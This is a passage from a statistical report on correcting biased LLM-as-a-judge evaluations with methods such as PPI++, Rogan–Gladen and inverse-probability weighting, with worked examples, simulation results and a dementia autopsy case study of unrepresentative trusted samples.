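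*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ranking holds in large samples for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, provided the expert labels are a random sample. It also derives the *efficient estimator*, which has the lowest variance any regular estimator can reach with these data. This estimator replaces each of the judge's labels with the average expert label among validation outputs the judge gave the same label. In the example, experts accepted 200 of the 240 outputs the judge passed and 10 of the 60 it failed, so the estimate is 0.80 × 200/240 + 0.20 × 10/60 = 0.70. This is the same calculation as the poverty rate in the previous section. For pass-or-fail grades, PPI++ with the best weight is equally precise in large samples.

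In simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which 20 to 200 had human labels, PPI++ and the efficient estimator typically gave intervals 35–55% narrower than the difference estimator's. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator.

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They used between 414 and 494 votes on each of three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and treated a random 10% of the votes as the validation sample. The 90% intervals had these average widths over 1,000 random splits:

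| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++, efficient estimator | 0.27–0.30 |
| Difference estimator | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

An interval 0.76 wide is almost useless for a win rate, which must lie between 0 and 1. Even the narrowest intervals are unimpressive, because the usual formula gives a width of about 0.25 using only the 41 to 49 human votes. Both judges predicted these votes poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

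Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own method. At a true rate of 50%, where the requirement is lowest, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both for Rogan–Gladen to beat human labels alone. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

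### When the expert labels come from another model

The case for Rogan–Gladen rests on a different situation. Suppose the 300 expert labels are left over from an earlier version of the model, whose outputs were acceptable only 50% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The judge passed 70% of the old outputs and passes 80% of the new ones. The methods then give these estimates of the new version's pass rate, which is really 70%:

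- Rogan–Gladen: 0.50 + 2 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 70%
- Difference estimator: 0.50 + 1 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 60%
- PPI++, with the weight of 0.6 that the old labels suggest: 0.50 + 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 56%

Here, a ten-point rise in the judge's pass rate reflects a twenty-point rise in quality, and only the weight of 2 accounts for this. In a random sample from the same population, the same weight mostly magnifies chance differences.

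Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. They held the true rate at 50% and varied the rate in the labelled data from 25% to 75%, and only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found the same with real preference data, although they favor their own method, which converts the judge's scores into expected trusted labels. The true share of wins was about 51%. When the share in the labelled data ranged from 30% to 70%, their method's bias ran from −0.14 to +0.14, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007.

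A judge's sensitivity and specificity, estimated from expert labels on one model's outputs, can be reused for later models only if they stay the same from one model to the next. A judge that favors its own model family violates this assumption, called measurement stability.

Fiedler shows how badly this can go. The study compared the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. These were the estimates of its lead:

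| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38). Because of this difference, sharing the labels between the two models biased the comparison, and dividing by a small J enlarged the bias. Of the four methods, only PPI++ with separate labels put the right model ahead, and its interval narrowly missed the true lead.

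Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether the two values differ. If they clearly differ, the models cannot share labels, but sharing can be unsafe even when no clear difference appears. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9, with an interval that excluded zero. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps. It warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the record of steps the judge reads, so rates measured on one agent do not in general apply to another. It advises reporting a range of possible values where the labelled data do not cover the agent in question.

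Landesberg and Narayan suggest using 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new model to check whether the average error after correction is still zero. In their experiment, a correction learned on Llama 3.3 70B passed this test for the same model with a different prompt and for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a version told to give bad answers, overstating their quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

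A developer who can have experts grade a random sample of the outputs being evaluated should therefore use PPI++ or the efficient estimator, because both remain valid whatever causes the judge's mistakes. Rogan–Gladen has higher variance and is worth using only when the labels have to come from a different set of outputs and there is good evidence that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets.

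### Judges that give scores

Many judges give a score, say from 1 to 10, and converting it to a pass or a fail loses information. PPI++ can use the scores directly, but its single weight suits a straight-line relationship between score and quality. It fits poorly if experts accept nearly everything above 7 and nearly nothing below. The efficient estimator estimates the average expert label at each score, averages these predictions over all the outputs, and corrects for the average error that remains in the validation sample. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, all the corrected methods had valid intervals when the relationship was curved, but those that estimated its shape had the narrowest.

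Landesberg and Narayan compared a method of this kind with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, using the same trusted labels for both. Both methods' 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. Their method's margin was about 1.5 points either way, compared with about 13.6 points for Rogan–Gladen, even with the best of five cut-offs for turning scores into verdicts. Part of the gap arises because Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which averaged 0.41 here. The rest comes from the detail lost when scores are turned into verdicts.

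### Intervals that ignore error in the correction

The most common mistake in correcting the judge's score is to treat the correction as exact, which makes the reported interval too narrow. In the running example, a developer who does this subtracts 10 points from the judge's pass rate and keeps the judge's margin of 0.8 points, which gives an interval from 69.2% to 70.8%. The corrected estimate's standard error is actually 2.3 points, so an interval this narrow would contain the true pass rate only about 26% of the time.

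Landesberg and Narayan measured this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the source of the trusted labels. Using another AI model as the standard makes this a test of the statistics rather than of agreement with experts. They used between 250 and 2,500 prompts at a time and gave 5% or 25% of them trusted labels. Intervals that were supposed to contain the truth 95% of the time did so at the following rates:

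| How the interval treats the correction | Share of intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|
| As exact | 15–52% |
| As uncertain, by refitting it with part of the trusted labels left out | 70–89% |
| As uncertain, by resampling the data and refitting it each time, with a further correction for bias | 93–99% |

The worst result, 15%, came from the largest sample with the smallest share of trusted labels. Adding more judged outputs narrowed the reported interval but did little to improve the correction. With 1,000 prompts and 50 trusted labels, uncertainty about the correction made up about 90% of the total variance.

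*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows the same limit for the Rogan–Gladen estimator, whose variance has separate terms for the judge's pass rate, sensitivity and specificity. Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term. In the running example, the 300 expert labels account for about 97% of the difference estimator's variance, so increasing the judged outputs from 10,000 to a million would reduce the standard error only from 0.0232 to 0.0229. Divekar found that the gains levelled off at about 100 judged searches for each human-labelled one, with 3,000 judged searches giving almost the same precision as 60,000.

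An interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates may be too wide to settle a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared two experimental conditions, with 48 calibration labels for each. After a Rogan–Gladen correction that allowed for the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, the interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

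## How many expert labels an AI judge can save

In the running example, 300 expert labels combined with the judge's 10,000 grades give an estimate about as precise as 440 expert labels alone would. More grades would add little, so the gain depends mainly on how well the judge's grades predict the expert labels.

### Correlation and savings

Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. With the best weight λ, the variance of the PPI++ estimate is

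(Var(Y) / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)).

The first factor is the variance of the expert labels alone. When N is much larger than n, the second factor is close to 1 − ρ², so each expert label does the work of

gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. The share of expert labels that the judge saves is then ρ² itself. In the example, ρ² = 0.105² / (0.16 × 0.21) = 0.33, which gives a gain of about 1.5 and saves a third of the labels.

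The table shows how many expert labels a developer needs for a given 95% margin when the true pass rate is 70% and the judge can grade as many outputs as necessary. The judges are the three from the previous section, with their sensitivity and specificity in brackets.

| | Experts alone | Lenient judge (96%, 25%) | Judge in the example (95%, 55%) | Accurate judge (95%, 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
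| Squared correlation | – | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Gain | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Labels for ±5 points | 320 | 290 | 220 | 70 |
| Labels for ±3 points | 900 | 810 | 600 | 200 |
| Labels for ±2 points | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 440 |
| Labels for ±1 point | 8,100 | 7,300 | 5,400 | 1,800 |

For a margin of two points, the judge in the example reduces the number of labels needed from about 2,000 to about 1,350. If a developer has only 900 labels, the judge would reduce the margin from 3 points to about 2.5.

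*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for planning such studies, including when judge grades are limited. With only 10,000 judge grades, the study needs about 1,440 expert labels instead of 1,350. If the true pass rate differs from a fixed target by two points, a study with a two-point margin of error has only an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 4,100 expert labels without the judge, or 2,800 with it.

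When two models answer the same prompts, the number of expert labels a judge can save depends on how closely the difference between its scores for the two answers correlates with the difference between the experts' scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the square of this correlation is the share of human labels saved in the comparison. The correlation can be low even if the judge's scores correlate well with the experts' on each model separately. For instance, a judge that mostly recognizes which prompts are hard gives both models similar scores on each prompt, so its scores are little help in telling which model did better.

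### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examines how many expert labels a judge can save when it is no better than the model it grades. Developers of the strongest models often face this situation because they may have no stronger model to use as a judge.

The theorem compares the model's true pass rate, b, with the judge's *agreement*, the share of outputs that the judge grades correctly. If agreement is at least 50% but no higher than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The gain is therefore at most 2, so no debiasing method can cut the required number of trusted labels by more than half, however many outputs the judge grades. A debiasing method here means any unbiased estimator that uses a random sample of outputs with both trusted and judge labels and a further random sample with only judge labels.

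In the proof, Dorner and colleagues first show that no such estimator has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight, using the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators. So no other correction can achieve a gain above 1 / (1 − ρ²). They then write ρ² in terms of the pass rate, the agreement and the judge's specificity, and maximize it under the condition on agreement. The value approaches its maximum when the judge never passes a bad output, its agreement equals the model's pass rate, and both are close to 100%.

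An example shows why the limit is 2. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 outputs are good, and a judge grades 90% of the outputs correctly, its only mistakes being to fail good ones. It passes 800 good outputs and fails 100 good and 100 bad ones. Expert labels would add nothing about the 800 it passes, but an output it fails is equally likely to be good or bad. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge, so the gain is 1.8. In general, a judge that is as accurate as the model and errs only by failing good outputs has a gain of 2b, where b is the share of outputs that are good. The gain approaches 2 as b approaches 1.

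High agreement does not guarantee any saving. A judge that passed every output would have the same 90% agreement, because it would be right about the 900 good outputs and wrong about the 100 bad ones. Its gain would be 1, so it would save no expert labels.

The gain is also small when a model correctly answers every question the judge does, and some others. If each question has two possible answers, the judge shares all of the model's mistakes and passes them. It fails only correct answers, on questions it gets wrong itself. Dorner and colleagues prove that the gain in this case is at most 1.125, provided the judge's own accuracy is above 50%. Without correction, such a judge would rank better models lower.

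The theorem's condition does not hold in the running example, because the judge grades 83% of outputs correctly and only 70% of the model's outputs are acceptable. The theorem therefore does not rule out a gain above 2, but the actual gain is only 1.5 because the judge passes so many bad outputs. If the model improved while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the condition would start to hold once about 92% of the model's outputs were acceptable, and by then the gain would have fallen to 1.3.

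"No more accurate than the model" is a slightly loose summary of the condition. On questions with two options, agreement equals the judge's own accuracy on those questions. With more options, agreement can be higher than that accuracy, because a judge that gives one wrong answer still correctly marks a different wrong answer from the model as incorrect.

The theorem is about measuring an average, such as a pass rate, so it does not limit how many labels a judge could save in training a reward model.

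### Savings on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues estimated ρ² on three benchmarks and used it to calculate the largest possible gain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they replaced the answer key with the judge's own answers. The gain stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often far lower. On MT-Bench, where they used GPT-4's preferences between chatbots in place of experts', some gains came close to 2 but none reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the gain was below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

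A judge that is weaker overall may still be stronger in some subjects, so the researchers also looked at each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, no subject had a gain above 2. When those models judged GPT-4 instead, the gain exceeded 2 in six subjects with Claude as judge and in one with Llama.

Other results are similar. Divekar's shopping-search experiment corresponds to a gain of 1.6. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 had a Youden's J of at most 0.46. If wins and losses are about equally common in both the human votes and the models' verdicts, ρ² is roughly J², so the gain is at most about 1.3.

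### Very small samples

The formula for the gain ignores the error in estimating λ from the expert labels. With few labels, this error can cost more than the judge contributes. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated this cost exactly for an unlimited supply of judge grades. For normally distributed scores, PPI++ has a lower variance than the expert labels alone only if the correlation, ignoring its sign, is above

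1 / √(n − 2).

By this rule, the judge in the example (ρ = 0.57) starts to help at 6 labels and the lenient judge (ρ = 0.32) at 12. Pass-or-fail grades are not normally distributed, so these numbers are only a guide.

The confidence intervals are a bigger problem than the variance. The usual formula treats λ as known, although the developer chose it to make the estimated variance small on those same labels. The estimated variance is therefore always below the estimate for expert labels alone, even when the true variance is higher. Mani and colleagues tested this on data from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Although the correlation was strong (0.81), with 20 trusted labels the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from those labels alone.

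One remedy is *cross-fitting*, in which the developer splits the labels in half, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. This removes the slight bias from estimating λ and makes the intervals more reliable, but each λ is estimated from only half the labels. The judge in the example would start to help at 12 labels and the lenient judge at 24. If the judge's grades were pure noise, cross-fitted PPI++ with 20 labels would have 11% more variance than an estimate from the expert labels alone.

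Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that the problem is worst when the judge gives nearly everything the same label. They estimated how often language models refuse requests, using over 50,000 answers that humans had already checked. PPI++ was more accurate than the human labels alone across all the models together, but for some individual models its average error was up to 20% larger. The estimate of λ divides by the variance of the judge's labels, so a small variance magnifies any error in the numerator. The lenient judge in the table fails only about two outputs in 20, so the estimate of λ would depend heavily on how the experts labeled those two.

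Eyre and Madras propose pulling λ toward zero by adding a positive constant to the denominator, as in ridge regression. Where PPI++ did worse than human labels alone, the ridge version did about 10% better than them, as did a version that fits an S-shaped curve instead of a single weight. The improvement over human labels alone was largest at around 20 labels, and with more labels the ridge version became almost the same as PPI++.

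*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a Python package that reports corrected results only when it has at least 15 human labels. The cutoff is partly a judgement call. It draws on Eyre and Madras's results and on simulations in which, at about 15 labels, it was hardest to control false positives and still detect real differences. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition. In the running example, 30 labels would still leave a margin of about 13 points with the judge and 16 without it.

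Arawjo also suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.2, and aiming for 0.4, where the average gain in the simulations was 1.57. The ρ² of the judge in the example is between these two values, and that of the lenient judge is below 0.2.

### Ways around the limit

The simplest way to save more than half the labels is to use a judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues extend their theorem to show that if the judge's error rate is at least ε times the model's, the gain is at most 2 / ε. In the running example, the judge is wrong about 17% of outputs and the model fails on 30%, so ε is 0.57 and the limit is 3.5. A tenfold gain would require a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. The judge would have to grade at least 94% of outputs correctly for a model with a 70% pass rate, and at least 99% for a model with a 95% pass rate. Such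 accuracy is most plausible on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues replaced the judge's pass-or-fail grades with graded scores, using the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned to each model's answer. This consistently raised the gain. The gain slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge, but not for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, or for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. They also prove that the gain from PPI++ is at most 2 under a condition similar to the one for yes-or-no labels. The condition uses corrected scores, which replace each score with the share of good outputs among those that received it. The limit applies if the average probability that these corrected scores assign to the true labels is no higher than the model's pass rate.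 This result covers only PPI++, while the theorem for yes-or-no labels covers every unbiased estimator.

Outside knowledge of the judge's error rates could save much more. The factor-of-two limit assumes that the developer has to learn these rates from the expert labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that if the rates are known exactly, the gain is

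1 + (N / n) × ρ²,

which keeps growing as the judge grades more outputs. In the running example it would be about 12, and the standard error would fall from 2.6 points to 0.8.

But small errors in the assumed rates can cancel this advantage. If the developer believed that the judge's specificity was 50% when it was really 55%, the estimated pass rate would be about three points too low, and more grades would not correct the error. Even if the developer knew the sensitivity exactly, the assumed specificity would have to be within three or four points of the true value for this method to beat PPI++. The 300 expert labels include only 90 bad outputs, so a specificity estimate based on them has a standard error of about five points. The developer would need better evidence, such as a large earlier study of the same judge on similar outputs.

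As a compromise, Shen and colleagues restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range instead of fixing them. Their method, *constrained maximum likelihood*, finds the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity that best explain all the labels, subject to limits on the last two. It is slightly biased but has lower variance, so a theorem about unbiased estimators does not apply to it. In their experiments, the limits came from the same human labels as the estimate, so they added no new information about the judge and mainly prevented extreme estimates.

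On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error modestly compared with PPI++ and similar methods, by up to about 9%, or as much as adding about 10% more human labels would. When labels were scarce, a version that set separate limits for outputs on which the judge was more or less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to adding roughly 40% more labels.

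## Dementia records checked by autopsy: when the trusted sample is unrepresentative

So far in this report, the experts have graded a random sample of outputs, but medical researchers often cannot choose whom to check. A pathologist can confirm the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease only after death, so the trusted labels come from people who agreed to an autopsy and have since died.

Shen, Isenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample*, work with such data from the Adult Changes in Thought study. Since 1994 the study has recruited random samples of people aged 65 or over without dementia from a health plan in Washington State. All N = 5,669 participants in the analysis have a cheap label, which is whether doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease. Only n = 837 have an autopsy, and they differ from the rest:

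| | All participants | Autopsied participants |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease | 19.4% | 37.9% |
| Any dementia diagnosis | 23.5% | 45.4% |
| Over 89 at last visit | 18.0% | 32.9% |
| White | 89.6% | 94.1% |

Much of this is because only people who have died can have an autopsy, but consent matters too. In another group of older Americans, *Lower mortality risk in APOE4 carriers with normal cognitive ageing* found that the odds of an autopsy were 2.7 times as high for white people as for others and rose with the severity of dementia.

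The autopsies found Alzheimer's disease in 32% of the 837. Measured against the autopsy results, the doctors' diagnoses had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 76%.

### How the bias propagates

As before, F is the cheap label and Y the trusted one. With many labels, the difference estimator gives

(mean of F in the target population) − (mean of F − Y in the trusted sample).

The true rate is the mean of F in the target population minus the mean of F − Y *in the target population*. Subtracting the true rate from the estimate leaves

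remaining bias = (mean error in the target population) − (mean error in the trusted sample).

The number of trusted labels does not appear in this formula, so collecting more of them in the same way leaves the bias as it was. An equivalent form shows when an unrepresentative sample does harm. If π is an item's chance of getting a trusted label, then

remaining bias = −Cov(π, F − Y) / (mean of π).

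A trusted sample can therefore be very unrepresentative and still give the right correction, as long as a record's chance of getting a trusted label is unrelated to the error in its untrusted label.

In the simulations that Shen and colleagues modelled on the dementia data, the doctors' error is related to selection into the trusted sample. Doctors diagnose the disease in 30% of the simulated population, but only 14% have it, so the mean error is +16 points. In the selected sample, doctors diagnose it in 40% and 37% have it, so the mean error is only +3 points. The difference estimator would subtract the sample's mean error from the population's diagnosis rate, giving 30 − 3 = 27%, almost twice the true rate.

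The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer here: (0.30 − 0.24) / (0.67 − 0.24) = 14%. Sensitivity (67%) and the false positive rate (24%) are the same for everyone in the simulation, so the values measured in the selected sample also apply to the whole population. The mean error doesn't, because false positives occur only in people without the disease, who make up a smaller share of the selected sample.

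The real data do not fit this assumption. Only 19.4% of the participants have a diagnosis, less than the 24% expected from false positives alone, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate of prevalence is −11%. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the specificity estimate is based on about 570 people. Doctors probably make fewer false diagnoses among the other participants, who are younger and healthier.

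### Estimating the effect of hypertension

Shen and colleagues wanted to know how much hypertension raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, not how common the disease is. They combine two estimates:

- **From the autopsies:** compare people with and without hypertension, counting each autopsied person in inverse proportion to their estimated chance of an autopsy. Someone from a group in which one in ten has an autopsy counts ten times.
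- **From the diagnoses:** make the same comparison with everyone's clinical diagnosis and divide the difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.43. This is Rogan–Gladen for a difference between two groups, in which the false positives cancel.

Both also adjust for differences between people with and without hypertension, such as age. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two, with weights chosen to minimize its variance.

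The method assumes that the chance of an autopsy depends only on recorded characteristics, that the model of this chance is correct, and that everyone has some chance of an autopsy. The last condition is hard to meet for participants who are still alive. The method also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same for everyone.

The simulations had 5,000 people, about 850 of them with trusted labels, and a true effect of about 7 percentage points. With a selected sample, the results over 5,000 runs were:

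| Estimator | Bias, in points | Standard error, in points | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone, unweighted | +11.9 | 4.9 | 32% |
| Older combined method that assumes a random sample | −2.6 | 3.3 | 87% |
| Trusted labels alone, weighted | 0.0 | 2.6 | 94% |
| All diagnoses, corrected for their error rates | 0.0 | 3.6 | 95% |
| Best weighted average of the last two | +0.1 | 2.1 | 94% |

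Using the trusted labels without weights gives the worst estimate of the effect, about 19 points, even though every label is correct. The results in the lower rows are good partly because the simulated data satisfy the method's assumptions.

In the real data, the corrected estimates ranged from 3 to 8 points, and the estimate from the uncorrected diagnoses was much smaller. Adjusting for selection made little difference. However, the impossible prevalence suggests that 0.43 is the wrong divisor. If specificity among all participants were 90%, with sensitivity unchanged, the divisor would be 0.57 and the corrected effect estimated from the diagnoses would be a quarter smaller.

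### Easy and hard tasks

The developer in the running example can run into the same problem. Suppose half of the 10,000 outputs come from easy tasks, on which the judge overstates the pass rate by 2 points, and half from hard tasks, on which it overstates it by 18. Its mean error is still +10 points. But experts prefer tasks they can check quickly, so 270 of the 300 trusted labels come from easy tasks and 30 from hard ones. The mean error in the trusted sample is

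0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.036,

and the corrected pass rate is 0.80 − 0.036 = 0.764. The remaining bias is 0.10 − 0.036 = 0.064.

The 95% interval runs from about 72% to 80% and excludes the true 70%. With 3,000 labels collected in the same way, it would run from about 75% to 78%.

These errors are what one would expect if the judge's sensitivity (95%) and specificity (55%) were the same on both kinds of task, and 86% of the outputs on easy tasks were good but only 54% of those on hard tasks. The methods would then give these estimates on average:

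| Method | Estimated pass rate (true rate 70%) |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 82.8% |
| Judge's raw grades | 80.0% |
| PPI++ | 79.0% |
| Difference estimator | 76.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 70.0% |

The expert labels alone do worse than the uncorrected judge. PPI++ does worse than the difference estimator because it gives the judge less weight and so relies more on the unrepresentative labels.

Rogan–Gladen works here only because the judge's error rates are the same on easy and hard tasks. The mean errors would be the same if 80% of easy outputs and 60% of hard outputs were good, and the judge wrongly passed 22.5% of the bad easy outputs and 56% of the bad hard ones. Rogan–Gladen would then give about 76%, only slightly better than the difference estimator.

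### Weighting by density ratios

If the developer knows which tasks are hard, weighting the labels removes the bias whatever the judge's error rates are. The weight is the *density ratio*, which is how much more common a kind of item is in the target population than in the trusted sample. It is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for easy tasks and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for hard ones. The weighted mean error is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.10, and the corrected pass rate is 0.70. (The same ratios can weight the examples in a training loss.)

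The cost is precision, because half of the correction now depends on 30 labels. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted labels that would be as precise:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 300² / (270 × 0.56² + 30 × 5²) = 108.

This figure assumes that the judge's errors vary equally on both kinds of task. They vary more on hard ones, so the true loss is somewhat larger. The 95% margin is about 8.3 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sample of 300. If experts graded 300 random outputs without a judge, the margin would be 5.2 points, which is also smaller than 8.3. If only three of the 300 labels came from hard tasks, the effective sample size would be 12.

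Weighting can reduce the effective size of an autopsy sample even more. *Loneliness, cerebrovascular and Alzheimer's disease pathology, and cognition* weighted 680 autopsies to represent Americans aged 65 or over. The weighting lowered the share of brains with a moderate or high likelihood of Alzheimer's disease from 56% to 15%. The weights had a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 4.4, which implies an effective sample size of about 55.

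With more than one or two characteristics to adjust for, it is easier to model each item's chance of getting a label, ξ, and weight by 1/ξ. Datta and Polson (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Inverse Probability Weighting*, connect this correction, which the original PPI paper already covered, to standard estimators from survey sampling. The weighted error is

(sum of (F − Y)/ξ over the labelled items) / (sum of 1/ξ over the labelled items).

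In the example, ξ is 270/5,000 = 5.4% for easy tasks and 30/5,000 = 0.6% for hard ones, so each hard label counts nine times as much as an easy one, as with density ratios. Dividing by the number of items instead of the sum of 1/ξ gives the *Horvitz–Thompson* form, which is exactly unbiased if ξ is known. The version above, the *Hájek* form, is slightly biased but often has lower variance.

Datta and Polson tested this on simulated populations of 10,000 in which a recorded characteristic affected both the outcome and the chance of a label. Estimates from the labels alone were about 10 points too high, and their 95% intervals contained the true rate 41% of the time with 100 labels and 0.5% with 500. Weighted PPI had a bias of at most 0.3 points, and its intervals contained the true rate 93–96% of the time. Unweighted PPI did almost as well, with a bias below one point. This fits the covariance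 formula, because the predictions' errors were almost unrelated to the characteristic that affected who got a label.

Datta and Polson estimated ξ with a model of the correct form, and the estimate worked as well as the true ξ. A developer who fits such a model to experts' past choices can't be sure its form is correct. If experts avoided long programs and the model includes difficulty but not length, some bias may remain.

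Unequal sampling is fine when the researcher controls it. Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Estimation of Causal Effects Under Two-Phase Sampling*, study checks of HIV patients' records in which the chance of a check depends on what the records already show. Such a design can be much more efficient than a random sample, especially when the outcome is rare. Because the researchers set the probabilities, they know ξ and can make sure it is never zero.

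### When the trusted sample has no hard tasks

If experts grade only easy tasks, computing the density ratio for hard tasks would require dividing by zero. Calibrating a judge separately for different groups doesn't solve this problem. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a method of this kind and warns that it may not protect groups absent from the calibration data.

What remains is a range of possible values. The labels show that 86% of the easy outputs are good. Without assumptions, the share of good outputs on hard tasks could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall pass rate lies between

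0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0 = 43% and 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 1 = 93%.

The economist Charles Manski worked out bounds of this kind in 1989, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts. Their width equals the share of items that the labels give no information about, which is one half here, so labeling more easy tasks would not narrow them.

Assumptions about the judge can narrow the range of possible pass rates. If the judge overstates the pass rate on hard tasks by an amount h, the overall rate is 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5h = 0.79 − 0.5h. A developer who is confident that the judge is at least as lenient on hard tasks as on easy ones can set h to at least 0.02, which lowers the upper bound from 93% to 78%. The developer can also use the formula to find how large h must be to change a decision. If the required pass rate is 75%, the model fails when h is above 0.08.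 The developer may not know h exactly but may still have a view on whether it could be that large.

### When labelling depends on the unseen truth

Weighting works if everything that affects both the chance of a label and the judge's error is recorded. It fails if the chance of a label depends on the quality of the output. Suppose experts investigate user complaints about bad outputs, so that a bad output is twice as likely as a good one to get a trusted label. In the running example, only 54% of the labelled outputs would then be good. The difference estimator would give 62%. Weighting the labels so that the judge's passes and fails appear in the right proportions would give a worse estimate, 59%, because bad outputs are still overrepresented among outputs with the same grade.

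Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, tested this on 46,418 records of American housing prices, incomes and other local data, with both true values and predictions from satellite images. They made housing priced above a cut-off (the 60th or 80th percentile) 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to get a label. They then estimated how price depends on income, night-time lighting and road length. All six methods they tried, including PPI, PPI++ and using the labels alone, gave biased estimates, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

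The result covers methods that learn the judge's average error, or something like it, from the labelled items. In the complaints example, Rogan–Gladen would still give 70%, as it did with labels from an earlier version of the model. It depends on the judge's grade being unrelated to the chance of a label among outputs of the same true quality.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) builds a more general method on this condition. Its main example is customer ratings, which people with extreme opinions are more likely to leave. Without further information, the average rating on a scale from 1 to M could lie anywhere in a range of width (M − 1) × (share of ratings missing). In the running example, with 210 good outputs among 300 labels and 9,700 unlabelled outputs, the share of good outputs could be anywhere from 2.1%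 to 99.1%.

Chen and colleagues then have a language model read every customer's conversation and estimate the customer's satisfaction. These estimates may be biased or noisy. The method considers every possible pattern of missing ratings and discards those that do not fit the distribution of the estimates among customers who left no rating. In experiments based on real customer-service conversations, this narrowed the bounds by about 89%. When the labels are pass-or-fail and the model does better than chance, the bounds shrink to a single value, the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

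The condition fails if the judge's grade affects which outputs get a trusted label. A developer who sends experts mostly the outputs that the judge failed will underestimate the judge's sensitivity. Weighting works in this case because the grades are on record. The developer needs to find out how outputs reached the experts before choosing a correction.

### Checks and sensitivity analysis

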